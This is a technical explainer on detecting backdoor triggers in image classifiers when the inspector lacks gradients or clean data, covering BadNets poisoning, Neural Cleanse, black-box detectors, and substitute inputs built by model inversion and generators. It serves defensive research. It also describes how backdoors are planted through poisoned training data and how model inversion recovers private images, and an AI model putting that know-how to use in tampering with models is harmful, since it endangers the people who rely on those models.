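# Finding backdoor triggers in image classifiers without gradients or clean data

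## The standard trigger search and the access it assumes

An image classifier is a trained model, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as digits, faces or types of road sign. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in the model during training. The model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The trigger might be a small sticker in one corner. The attack success rate is the share of pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

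Trigger inversion is a way to check a trained model for a backdoor. The inspector does not know what the trigger looks like or which class it targets, so they search, for each class, for a small patch that would make the model assign every input to that class. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the rest is suspect. The search usually requires the model's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes) and clean data, which are correctly labelled, trigger-free images like those the model was trained on. Many people with good reason to inspect a model lack one or both.

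### Planting a backdoor

Detection research usually starts from the attack described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker controls training, either because a customer has outsourced it or because the attacker publishes a trained model for others to download. The attacker stamps the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, labels the copies with the target class, adds them to the training set and trains as usual.

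Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairs of different source and target digits. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack, and at most 0.09% of triggered images were not classified as the attacker's target digit. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

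They then tested road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

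A customer would naturally check a model's accuracy on held-out images, but a backdoored model passes because those images contain no triggers. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US road-sign network to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers, and the new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a component and must put the backdoor entirely in the weights. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

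### The search, one class at a time

To search for a trigger, an inspector needs a way to write down any possible trigger as numbers. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use two arrays. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how strongly the trigger covers that pixel. The pattern p holds the colours the trigger puts there. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

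x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0, the original stays. If m is 0.25, the original pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern has brightness 40, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. Real stickers need only masks of zeros and ones, but intermediate values let the search change the mask gradually.

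For a candidate target class c, Neural Cleanse then solves

minimise over m and p:  ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · |m|,  for x in X

Here f is the model, X is a set of clean images, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to class c. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and close to zero when the model is nearly sure of c. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values. For a sticker with hard edges, this is the number of pixels covered, so a 4 × 4 square counts 16. The weight λ balances the two terms, and raising it makes the patch smaller but causes it to fail on more images. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as c, and they report that detection is not sensitive to this threshold.

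Each step of the search stamps the current trigger on clean images, runs them through the model, computes how the objective changes with each value in m and p, and adjusts all those values slightly to lower the objective. The optimizer is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. When the search converges, the inspector records the mask's size and repeats the search for the next class, so a model with 43 classes yields 43 candidate triggers.

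Every class yields some trigger if the patch may grow large enough, since the patch could cover the whole picture with a photograph of that class. The smallest size that works should differ between honestly trained and backdoored models. In an honestly trained model, the patch has to outweigh the evidence for the true class in every picture, and nothing in training made a handful of pixels decisive. In a backdoored model, the attacker's own trigger already works for the target class, so the smallest working mask cannot be larger than the attacker's. Wang and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities, in which the minimum for the target class is at most the size of the planted trigger, which is far below the minimum for any other class. The first inequality holds almost by definition. The second rests on the expectations that attackers choose small triggers to avoid notice and that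 clean classes need large ones, and either can be wrong.

In five backdoored models, Wang and colleagues recovered masks smaller than the planted triggers. They planted a trigger of 16 pixels in a digit classifier and recovered a mask of size 12.0. In a model trained on GTSRB, a set of German road signs, they recovered 14.7 from 16, and in a face classifier called PubFig, 171 from 576. The gap was wider in two face models that other researchers had backdoored by designing the trigger to excite chosen neurons. The masks there measured 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the planted triggers, and were in a different part of the picture. The search finds a functional trigger, meaning any trigger that reaches the required attack success rate, which need not be the attacker's. This hardly matters for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, but it makes a recovered patch weak evidence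 of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### From mask sizes to a verdict

The inspector now has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its mask size's distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

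Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 40, 42, 38, 45, 41, 39, 44, 43, 37 and 8. The median is 40.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 32.5, and their median is 2.5. The scaled deviation is 2.5 × 1.4826 = 3.71, so the last class has an index of 32.5 / 3.71 = 8.8, far over the cutoff. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the 8 would lower the mean and raise the standard deviation, giving the last class a score under 3.

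If the 8 is replaced with a 30, from a clean class that is a little easier to reach than the others, the median and the scaled deviation do not change. The index is 10.5 / 3.71 = 2.8, and the inspector wrongly flags a harmless model. In this example, any class with a mask below about 33 is flagged because the other nine sizes are so close together. If those nine were spread four times as widely around the same median, the scaled deviation would be 14.8 and even the original 8 would score only 2.2. The index therefore depends on the spread of the clean classes' mask sizes as much as on the suspect class.

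Wang and colleagues state that a class beyond the cutoff of 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. If clean classes followed a normal distribution, the test would flag about 2.3% of them by chance, and roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. But every clean model they tested stayed under 2, including models with 1,283 and 2,622 classes, where a normal distribution would put dozens of classes past the cutoff. The cutoff is better treated as a rule of thumb that worked on their models.

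All six of their backdoored models scored above 3. In two of them, though, the search also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 in a face classifier with 1,283 classes and one in another face model. Wang and colleagues reply that the warning is useful because these classes are easier to reach than the others, and that their repair procedure patches them too. That is a fair answer for an owner who means to repair the model, but it helps much less when an inspector has to say whether somebody tampered with it.

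### The present standing of trigger inversion

The broadest test of the idea so far comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Teams built detectors, which the programme's evaluators scored on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The report also describes it as computationally intensive.

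The main alternative to trigger inversion was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs. It is fast and works well on small models, but it has to learn from a set of models known to be clean or backdoored, and it becomes less reliable on large architectures. It also gives only a degree of suspicion, whereas trigger inversion produces a patch that anyone can test by adding it to new images and checking the model's output.

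Trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the five image-classification rounds that the report lists, the best inversion scores were 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.86. Another team's inversion detector scored only 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61 in three of those rounds, so performance depends a lot on how the search is set up and how the detector turns the search's output into a verdict.

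Some of these detectors also used resources that an ordinary inspector lacks. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, runs a gradient search for many candidate patches, then feeds their shape, colour and effect into a second network trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. Someone who has bought one road-sign classifier does not have those examples, and TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in their number.

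False alarms like the one in the ten-class example also occurred in the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by themselves, by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grass. A search for small patches finds these too, which caused many false positives in the second TrojAI round. A system called Ex-Ray addresses this by comparing the neurons that the recovered patch affects with the neurons that separate the two classes in clean pictures. If the two sets are largely the same, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural. According to the report, it improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Ex-Ray has to read and replace activations inside the network and needs clean samples of both classes, so someone who can only send pictures and read answers can't use it.

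### Where the search uses gradients and clean images

The Neural Cleanse objective involves both gradients and clean data. The search uses gradients to minimise over the mask m and the pattern p. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern has 3,072, and the search has to know which way to move each of these 4,096 values. With access to the model's internals, a single backward pass gives all the directions. Without that access, nudging the values one by one would take more than 4,000 queries per image for a single step, where a query means sending the model one input and reading one output.

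How much an inspector loses without gradients depends on what the model returns. With probability access, the model returns the probability of every class for each query. The inspector can then compute the loss exactly for any candidate trigger, but must estimate from repeated queries which changes to the trigger lower it. With label-only access, the model returns only the most probable class, so the inspector can only count how many stamped images are classified as c. If a new patch raises the probability of c from 0.10 to 0.30 but another class still ranks first, the count stays the same and the inspector cannot tell that the patch is better.

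The clean images enter the search at "for x in X". Wang and colleagues mostly used the training set itself, and found that test images worked about as well. The search uses the images' labels mainly to leave out images that already belong to the candidate class c, since the loss compares the model's output with c and never with the image's true class. The search depends much more on having images that the model spreads over its classes in the normal way, so it may be possible to replace the clean images.

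Researchers have relaxed these requirements in different combinations. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues replace clean data with inputs generated from the model itself. They call their method black-box, which other researchers dispute. In *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) keep the Neural Cleanse objective but optimize it using only queries, assuming that the model returns class probabilities. Their method, B3D, uses clean validation images, and a variant, B3D-SS, uses synthetic ones.

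Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, assume a developer who has one model, a small set of clean samples and no access to the model's internals. Their method needs more than the predicted label, because it optimizes a smoothed attack success rate that reflects improvements too small to change any image's predicted label. *AEVA* (2021) presents a backdoor detector for models that return only a label. Popovic and colleagues compared the settings of 22 earlier techniques and name two, B3D and AEVA, that work in their own setting, so both can work with a small clean set.

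The table lists each method under the access it was designed for. An inspector with more access than a method needs can also use that method.

| Data the inspector holds | Gradients | Probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean set | Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues | B3D, by Dong and colleagues | As for a few clean images |
| A few clean images | Neural Cleanse, on a sample of test images | DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues | *AEVA* |
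| No clean data | DeepInspect, by Chen and colleagues (black-box by its own description) | B3D-SS, by Dong and colleagues | None of these six |

The distinction between a clean set and a few clean images is imprecise because none of these papers gives a cutoff.

Someone who downloads a model has its weights and therefore falls in the gradient column, but may not have clean data. Gu and colleagues observed that models in public repositories typically come with associated training and validation sets, which would put the inspector in the top row. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite, because training data often contains personal information and vendors leave it out. Even if images come with the model, they may not be clean. In the threat model of Popovic and colleagues, the attacker supplies the few clean samples, so images from an independent source are safer.

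A hospital or a bank that pays for a classifier through an API can only send queries, and the vendor decides whether the answers include probabilities. Dong and colleagues add that an organization that owns the weights may hire an outside party if it lacks the skill to inspect its own model, and privacy rules may then restrict that party to queries. Access is most limited on embedded devices. Popovic and colleagues describe models shipped as an executable that the developer can run but not open or differentiate. A camera unit in a car may output only a label such as "stop sign".

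A device of that last kind belongs in the bottom right cell if the inspector has no images like those it was trained on. B3D-SS, from the neighbouring cell, cannot be applied directly because it uses class probabilities to shape its synthetic images, and the device returns none. The practical solution is usually to collect a small set of suitable images, which brings the inspector back to the case AEVA addresses. This is easy for road signs or handwritten digits but much harder for medical scans or the faces of a company's own staff, where the gap remains a real problem.

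## Making substitute inputs when there is no clean data

Neural Cleanse tests each candidate trigger on clean images, so the choice of images affects which patches qualify and how large the smallest one is. An inspector without clean data has to make substitute images. These do not have to be recognizable, because the search uses only the model's response to them.

Dong and colleagues give two requirements for a good set of substitute inputs. The planted trigger must send them to the target class, as it does real pictures, and few other small patches should have the same effect. If the planted trigger works on only 70% of the substitutes, a search that requires 99% will reject it and return a larger mask, and the target class may no longer stand out. If the substitutes are too easy to flip, every class gets a small mask, which also makes the target class hard to pick out.

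### Balancing the set over predicted classes

The set also has to be balanced across the classes the model predicts. Suppose an inspector sends 1,000 random images to a ten-class model and the model assigns 995 of them to class 3. The search for a class 3 trigger then succeeds with an empty mask, because 99.5% of the images are already in class 3, and the class looks backdoored whether or not anyone tampered with the model. Neural Cleanse drops the images already in the target class, but here that leaves only five, and a patch that flips five images is much easier to find than one that flips hundreds. With 100 images in each predicted class, a patch for class 3 has to flip about 890 of the other 900.

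Real photographs from the wrong source can cause the same problem. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used a backdoored model to label public images of the same general kind as its training data, and some classes received too few images or none. An inspector who gathers pictures from the web should therefore sort them by the model's prediction first, then use one of the methods below to add images to the classes that lack them.

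### Model inversion with gradients

Model inversion means optimizing an input until the model assigns it confidently to a chosen class. It began as a privacy attack. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, recovered recognizable images of people's faces from a model, given only a person's name and access to the model. DeepInspect uses the same technique to build a substitute set. For each class t, it minimises over the input x

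1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

where f(x; t) is the probability the model gives to class t. The search starts from a random image, computes how the objective changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the probability is close to 1. A new random start gives a new image of the same class.

AuxInfo is an optional term that encodes what the inspector knows about how real inputs look. A common choice is total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) uses it to denoise inverted images.

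Plain gradient descent on the first term, 1 − f, can barely move at the start. A random image may give class t a probability of only 0.01, and there the slope of 1 − f with respect to the model's raw score for that class is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at the same point is 0.99, so cross-entropy is worth trying if inversions stall.

This route requires gradients but can work from very few images. When Chen and colleagues timed DeepInspect, they recovered five images per class, or 215 for a road-sign model with 43 classes. They also ran Neural Cleanse with inverted images on road-sign models that had square triggers of several sizes, and it missed the triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels. DeepInspect, which trains a generator to produce triggers, found all of them from the same images. With clean data the two methods performed about equally well,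 so the inverted images probably caused most of the misses.

Inversion in pixel space gets worse as images get larger and more varied. According to Chen, Zeng and colleagues, it works well on handwritten digits and road signs, but on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and on faces it produces noise-like images that usually fail in later steps. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack* reports that inverted images work as well as real ones for training a network, even though they look quite different. They could still be poor test cases for triggers, because training does not depend on how easily a small patch changes an image's predicted class.

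### Model inversion through queries

B3D-SS, the variant of B3D for inspectors without clean data, carries out the same optimization using only the model's output probabilities. Dong and colleagues draw n random images for each class c and lower the cross-entropy loss ℓ(c, f(x)) of each image x with the update

x ← x − η · (1 / kσ) · Σⱼ ℓ(c, f(x + δⱼ)) · δⱼ

Here η is the step size, σ is a noise scale, and δ₁ to δₖ are noise images drawn from a normal distribution. Each noise image is weighted by the loss it produces. Suppose k is 2 and the two draws are opposites, δ and −δ, with losses of 2.0 and 1.6. The sum is 2.0δ − 1.6δ = 0.4δ, and subtracting it moves x towards −δ, the direction with the lower loss. With random draws the estimate is noisier, but its direction is correct on average.

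As printed, the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would overwhelm the image. Dong and colleagues' corresponding formula for the trigger pattern multiplies the noise by σ, which they set to 0.1. Implementations of the image step should probably do the same.

The experiments used 100 synthetic images per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,300 for the German road signs. The images started as uniform random noise, and each estimate used 50 noise draws. The searches with real data used 10,000 and 12,630 test images. Dong and colleagues expected more images to help the search avoid poor local solutions, but found a few thousand sufficient and did not try more. Making the set takes many queries, since one update of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images uses 50,000.

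The method also depends on fine-grained probabilities. Fredrikson and colleagues found that a vendor can block their kind of inversion by revealing only rounded confidence values, with almost no loss of usefulness. Rounding obstructs an inspector in the same way. If the vendor rounds to one decimal, most small noise images leave the output unchanged, and the sum above gives no information about direction.

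Problems with the substitutes show up in the recovered masks. For CIFAR-10 models with a one-pixel trigger, B3D recovered masks with an average size of 0.82 from real images, while B3D-SS recovered masks averaging 3.73 from synthetic ones. With the VGG-16 architecture, the averages were 1.09 and 9.25. The smallest working mask should never exceed the planted trigger, so a mask of 9 for a trigger of 1 means either that the planted pixel failed on some of the substitutes or that the search got stuck. The larger masks did not ruin detection, because the clean classes of a normal CIFAR-10 model needed masks of about 26 to 62 in the two query-based searches. But the margin was much narrower. On the VGG-16 models with one-pixel triggers, B3D-SS flagged clean classes alongside the real target in 20 of 50 cases, compared with 14 for B3D.

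### Images from a generator trained on other data

Random noise stopped working when Dong and colleagues moved to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the size they used, 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. This may be part of the reason, because a step built from 50 noise images can move the picture in only 50 directions out of 150,528. They instead used images from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's pictures are realistic. With 1,000 BigGAN images for ten classes, B3D-SS came close to the searches that used real images.

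That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-known versions of BigGAN were trained on ImageNet, so the inspector in this experiment probably had a generator trained on the right distribution. Someone inspecting a classifier of X-rays or of a company's staff would have no such generator.

Sorting generated images by predicted class takes only labels, so an inspector can keep sampling until every class has enough images. This may give the owner of a label-only device an option where the access table has an empty cell. *AEVA* assumes 40 clean validation images per class, and sorted generator images might stand in for them, although the inspector should first try this on a model with a known backdoor. Classes that the generator never produces remain a problem. Privacy researchers have also worked on inversion from labels alone, and *DiffMI* (2025), a diffusion-based attack on face recognition,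 cites three such methods.

An inspector with access to the classifier's gradients can steer the generator instead of sorting its output. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach, called generative model inversion (GMI), after earlier attempts to invert neural networks had given unconvincing results. GMI searches over the generator's input vector z, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. It minimizes the sum of the classifier's loss for the chosen class and a penalty for images that the discriminator scores as unrealistic.

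### Making the substitutes stable

Realistic generated images can still be poor test cases. Chen, Zeng and colleagues searched for the trigger in a backdoored road-sign model using several sets of images. The trigger they found had a norm (a measure of its overall size) of 41.4 with real images, 32.2 with GMI images, and 35.7 with images from a better generator that looked nearly perfect. The two smaller triggers were false solutions, because the model's predictions on the generated images were so fragile that the same slight change to every image could flip most of them without involving the backdoor.

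Their method, FRED, searches a generator's input vectors as GMI does and adds two terms. The data-perturbation term rewards pictures for which the model's outputs stay the same after a small change δ. FRED optimizes δ rather than using random noise. For 4,500 rounds, it alternates between making δ as disruptive as possible for a batch of 40 pictures and adjusting the pictures to withstand it. The trigger norm on the resulting pictures rose to 39.2, close to the figure for real images.

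The model-perturbation term keeps the loss gradient with respect to the model's weights close to zero, as it is for training pictures. The term matters mainly for repair, because retraining a model on pictures with large gradients makes it lose what it learned in training. An inspector who only needs to know whether the model has a backdoor can probably drop the term.

FRED requires full access to the model, including gradients with respect to its weights, and a generator trained on related pictures. Chen, Zeng and colleagues trained the generator on Chinese road signs for a German road-sign model and on celebrity portraits for a face model. They generated 20 images per class for those two tasks and 40 for CIFAR-10. In a test on the road signs, the benefit levelled off above 20 images per class.

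FRED was built to remove backdoors, and the evidence for its use in trigger inversion is indirect. Neural Cleanse repairs a model by retraining it on correctly labeled images that carry the recovered trigger, so the repair usually fails when the search has recovered the wrong trigger. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, that remained on CIFAR-10 models after Neural Cleanse repaired them with images from different sources. The attacks range from a visible square to faint patterns across the whole image.

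| Attack | Before repair | Real training images | Other public photographs | Pixel-space inversion | GMI | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan square | 99.7 | 8.4 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.8 | 9.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| L0-invisible | 97.2 | 3.3 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| L2-invisible | 99.9 | 31.2 | 63.2 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 28.1 |
| Smooth | 94.7 | 43.4 | 68.9 | 89.3 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
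| Input-aware | 99.3 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

FRED came within about two points of real images, or did better, on all six attacks. Pixel-space inversion left the attack largely intact on five of them. Public photographs did about as badly, even though they are real images. One likely reason is that they lack some of the classes. The experiment also used the images for retraining, so the table does not isolate their effect on the trigger search.

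The generator's training data also matters. With a different repair method on CIFAR-10, FRED left attack success at 5% or less when the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 or either of two other collections, but at 24% when it was trained on Caltech-256. Caltech-256 was the smallest of the four, with about 30,600 pictures, and Chen, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the generator had not learned well enough.

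Even a few real images are worth considerable effort to obtain. In a CIFAR-10 test, one clean image per class plus 20 FRED images repaired the model better than 20 clean images per class. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, recovered working triggers from a single clean image, with attack success rates close to 100% on ImageNet classifiers. Their method needs gradients, which it takes from a version of the suspect model smoothed to be less sensitive to small changes in the input.

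### Diffusion models

Instead of a GAN, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *DISTIL* generates the trigger itself, so the inspector needs no substitute set. For each pair of a source class and a target class, the classifier's gradient guides every denoising step. Clean images of the source class are optional.

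This design is meant to reduce false solutions. A search over all possible pixel values may find only an adversarial perturbation, a small change that fools a model even without a backdoor. Restricting the search to what a diffusion model can produce excludes many of these. However, the method needs gradient access and more searches. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 ordered pairs of classes, compared with 43 candidate targets in Neural Cleanse.

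### When the substitutes already contain the trigger

A backdoored model learns its target class from both real members of the class and other images with the trigger added. Optimizing an input towards that class can reproduce either a real member or the trigger, and the trigger may be easier to reproduce because it covers only a few pixels.

There is good evidence that optimizing an input can reveal a planted trigger. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) started from random images, including pure noise, and changed them to maximize the response of neurons inside the model. The changes revealed the trigger in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, but showed no such pattern in a normally trained network. The researchers used this difference to build a data-free detector. Sun and Kolter saw the same effect when they optimized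 a clean picture towards the target class of a smoothed backdoored model. The backdoor pattern emerged even though the objective had no special terms to encourage it.

This contamination does little harm to the basic search. The affected pictures belong to the target class, so the search for that class doesn't use them. In the searches for other classes, the patch has to overcome the trigger already in those pictures, which if anything makes the clean classes' masks larger and the target class easier to spot.

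A trigger in the supposedly clean pictures does more damage to the steps after the search than to the search itself. Ex-Ray relies on clean pictures to tell planted triggers from natural ones. If the pictures of the target class contain the trigger, it could mistake the planted trigger for a natural one and clear a backdoored model. Repair also becomes harder, because retraining on those pictures strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class that the inspector wants to break.

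Pictures from a generator seem to be much safer. Chen, Zeng and colleagues used FRED to make 100 images per class from road-sign models with several kinds of backdoor, then trained a separate classifier to spot the triggers. The classifier was 100% accurate on held-out test images and found no triggers in the FRED images. It still found none when they optimized the images directly towards triggered versions of themselves, or when they poisoned 1% or 2% of the generator's own training data with one of the attacks. When they poisoned half of that data, the detection rate was only 2%.

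They also offer a proof that a GAN at equilibrium, where neither network can improve against the other, cannot produce triggered pictures. But the proof rules out triggered pictures only if the GAN comes within a certain distance of equilibrium, and that distance shrinks extremely fast as the generator's input vector gets longer. For a vector of 100 numbers and a generator whose output changes no faster than its input, the distance is below 10⁻⁷⁹. No real GAN gets that close, so the case for generators depends on the experiments.

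### Checks before the search

The simplest check is to run the finished set through the model once more and count the predicted classes. Every class should have about the same number of images, and the inspector should replace any image in the wrong class. If the model returns probabilities, the inspector can also check those, since an image classified with a probability of 0.4 will flip to another class more easily than one at 0.95.

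The inspector can then test stability by adding light random noise to each image and counting how many predictions change. A high count suggests that the search will return small false triggers. If few predictions change, that is weaker evidence that it won't, because a perturbation designed for the whole set can succeed where random noise fails. With gradients, the inspector can compute that perturbation directly and measure its size.

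The inspector can't check whether the planted trigger works on the substitutes for the suspect model, because the inspector doesn't know the trigger. The best alternative is to rehearse on two models trained on a similar public dataset, one clean and one with a BadNets trigger. The inspector makes substitutes for both by the method planned for the real inspection. Adding the known trigger to the backdoored model's substitutes should send nearly all of them to the target class. The clean model shows how much mask sizes vary among classes without a backdoor for this kind of image, and the anomaly index depends on this variation.

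To check the substitutes for triggers, the inspector can compare the images within each class and look for a small patch that recurs in the same place. Testing the patch by copying it onto images of other classes takes a few queries. If the predictions flip, the patch is a working trigger, and the inspector should use a generator to remake the images of the class it came from before using them for Ex-Ray or repair.

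It also helps to keep some images of each class, perhaps a fifth, out of the search and test the recovered triggers on them afterwards. A trigger that succeeds on 99% of the images used in the search but on far fewer of the others has overfitted to the search images. A smaller drop is normal. For the road-sign models with 3 × 3 triggers, the patches that Dong and colleagues recovered from synthetic images succeeded 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 98.9% for those recovered from real images.

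## Searching with gradients but no clean data

Someone who downloads a model without its data can still compute gradients. The simplest plan is to run Neural Cleanse on substitute images, but on images recovered from the model by inversion it was less reliable than DeepInspect, which Chen and colleagues built for this situation. Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect compares the sizes of the triggers that work for each class, but it finds those triggers differently. Two later detectors need no substitute images.

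### One generator for every class

DeepInspect trains a neural network, the generator, to produce triggers. The generator G(z, t) takes a vector of random numbers z and a class t, and outputs an array Δ of the same shape as the image. Adding Δ to a substitute image x gives the stamped image x + Δ. Training adjusts the generator until the inspected model D classifies x + Δ as t. The design comes from the conditional GAN, in which the generator receives a class as well as noise. DeepInspect replaces the GAN's discriminator with the inspected model, whose weights stay fixed.

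A Neural Cleanse mask replaces pixels, whereas Δ shifts their values. Changing a pixel's brightness to 40 takes a shift of −160 if it starts at 200 but only −60 if it starts at 100, so no single Δ can put the same grey sticker on both. A white sticker is easier because a large positive shift turns any pixel white if the software caps values at the maximum. The BadNets triggers in Chen and colleagues' tests were white squares, which suit an additive trigger. For a sticker in mid-range colours, the generator probably has to find a different trigger that also works.

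The training loss has three parts:

L_trigger = E[ nll(D(x + G(z, t)), t) ]

L_GAN = E[ mse(D_prob(x + G(z, t)), 1) ]

L_pert = E[ max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − θ) ]

E is the average over substitute images. L_trigger is the misclassification loss, which uses the negative log-likelihood (nll), the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse.

The adversarial loss, L_GAN, is the squared difference between 1 and D_prob, a probability from the model that Chen and colleagues do not define. They include this loss so that the model can't distinguish stamped images from the originals. The discriminator in an ordinary GAN is trained to make that distinction, but an inspected classifier is not. If D_prob is the probability of class t, the adversarial loss pushes the generator in the same direction as the misclassification loss.

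L_pert is a hinge loss that limits the trigger's size, ‖G(z, t)‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values in Δ. The loss is zero unless the size exceeds θ, a threshold that the inspector picks. With θ = 20, the loss is 0 for a trigger of size 15 and 30 for a trigger of size 50. Neural Cleanse instead penalizes any mask, however small.

The generator minimizes the weighted sum

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

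Chen and colleagues choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%. They use the same two weights for every class, whereas Neural Cleanse adjusts its weight λ separately during each class's search, so the success rate is worth checking for each class. If the triggers for one class work on only 60% of images, their size can't be compared with that of the others.

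At each training step, DeepInspect picks a class t at random, so one training run covers all classes. Neural Cleanse has to solve a separate optimization for each class, or 2,622 for the largest face model that Chen and colleagues inspected. DeepInspect's generator can reuse what it learns across classes, since changes that strongly affect the model's early layers are probably useful for many target classes. But each class gets only a small share of the training, and the approach saves time only on models with many classes.

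Chen and colleagues adapted a generator from public code for the digit and road-sign models, whose images are 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels. Their three other models took images of 224 × 224 pixels, which require a generator with more layers. They report that training one takes too much computation and is unstable, so they used an auto-encoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. They trained the auto-encoder on the inverted images and placed its decoder between the generator and the inspected model. The generator then only had to output a code, which the decoder expanded to full size.

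The decoder also restricts which triggers the generator can make, because it was trained to rebuild inverted images rather than stickers. The generator handled the triggers in these tests, which covered about 3% and 7% of the picture. A trigger of only a few pixels could be harder to produce, and Chen and colleagues did not test one on large images.

### An anomaly test for small triggers only

Once the generator is trained, the inspector measures the size of the triggers the generator makes for each class. DeepInspect uses the hinge loss as this measure, so every class with triggers smaller than θ scores zero. If the inspector sets θ so high that most classes score zero, the median is also zero and the test can't single out any class. The inspector should therefore set θ below the trigger size that clean classes need.

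Neural Cleanse estimates the spread of trigger sizes from all classes, including those with unusually large triggers, even though only small triggers are suspicious. DeepInspect uses a version of the median absolute deviation that ignores the large ones. It takes the median of all the sizes, keeps only the classes below it, and estimates the spread from their distances to the median. The rest works as in Neural Cleanse, with the same scaling and cutoff of 2, but Chen and colleagues call the index a deviation factor.

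Suppose a ten-class model gives sizes of 18, 32, 35, 37, 39, 41, 52, 64, 78 and 90. The median is 40. The ordinary method uses all ten distances from the median. Their median is 10, so the scaled spread is 14.8. The class with size 18 has an anomaly index of 22 / 14.8 = 1.5, and the inspector would clear the model. DeepInspect uses only the five classes below 40, whose distances are 22, 8, 5, 3 and 1. Their median is 5, so the scaled spread is 7.4 and the same class has a deviation factor of 3.0.

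But the estimate now uses half as many numbers, so it is less stable. If the classes with sizes 35 and 37 both had size 38, the median distance would fall to 2 and the scaled spread to 3.0. The clean class with size 32 would then have a factor of 2.7, and the inspector would suspect it as well. This instability matters less for models with hundreds of classes.

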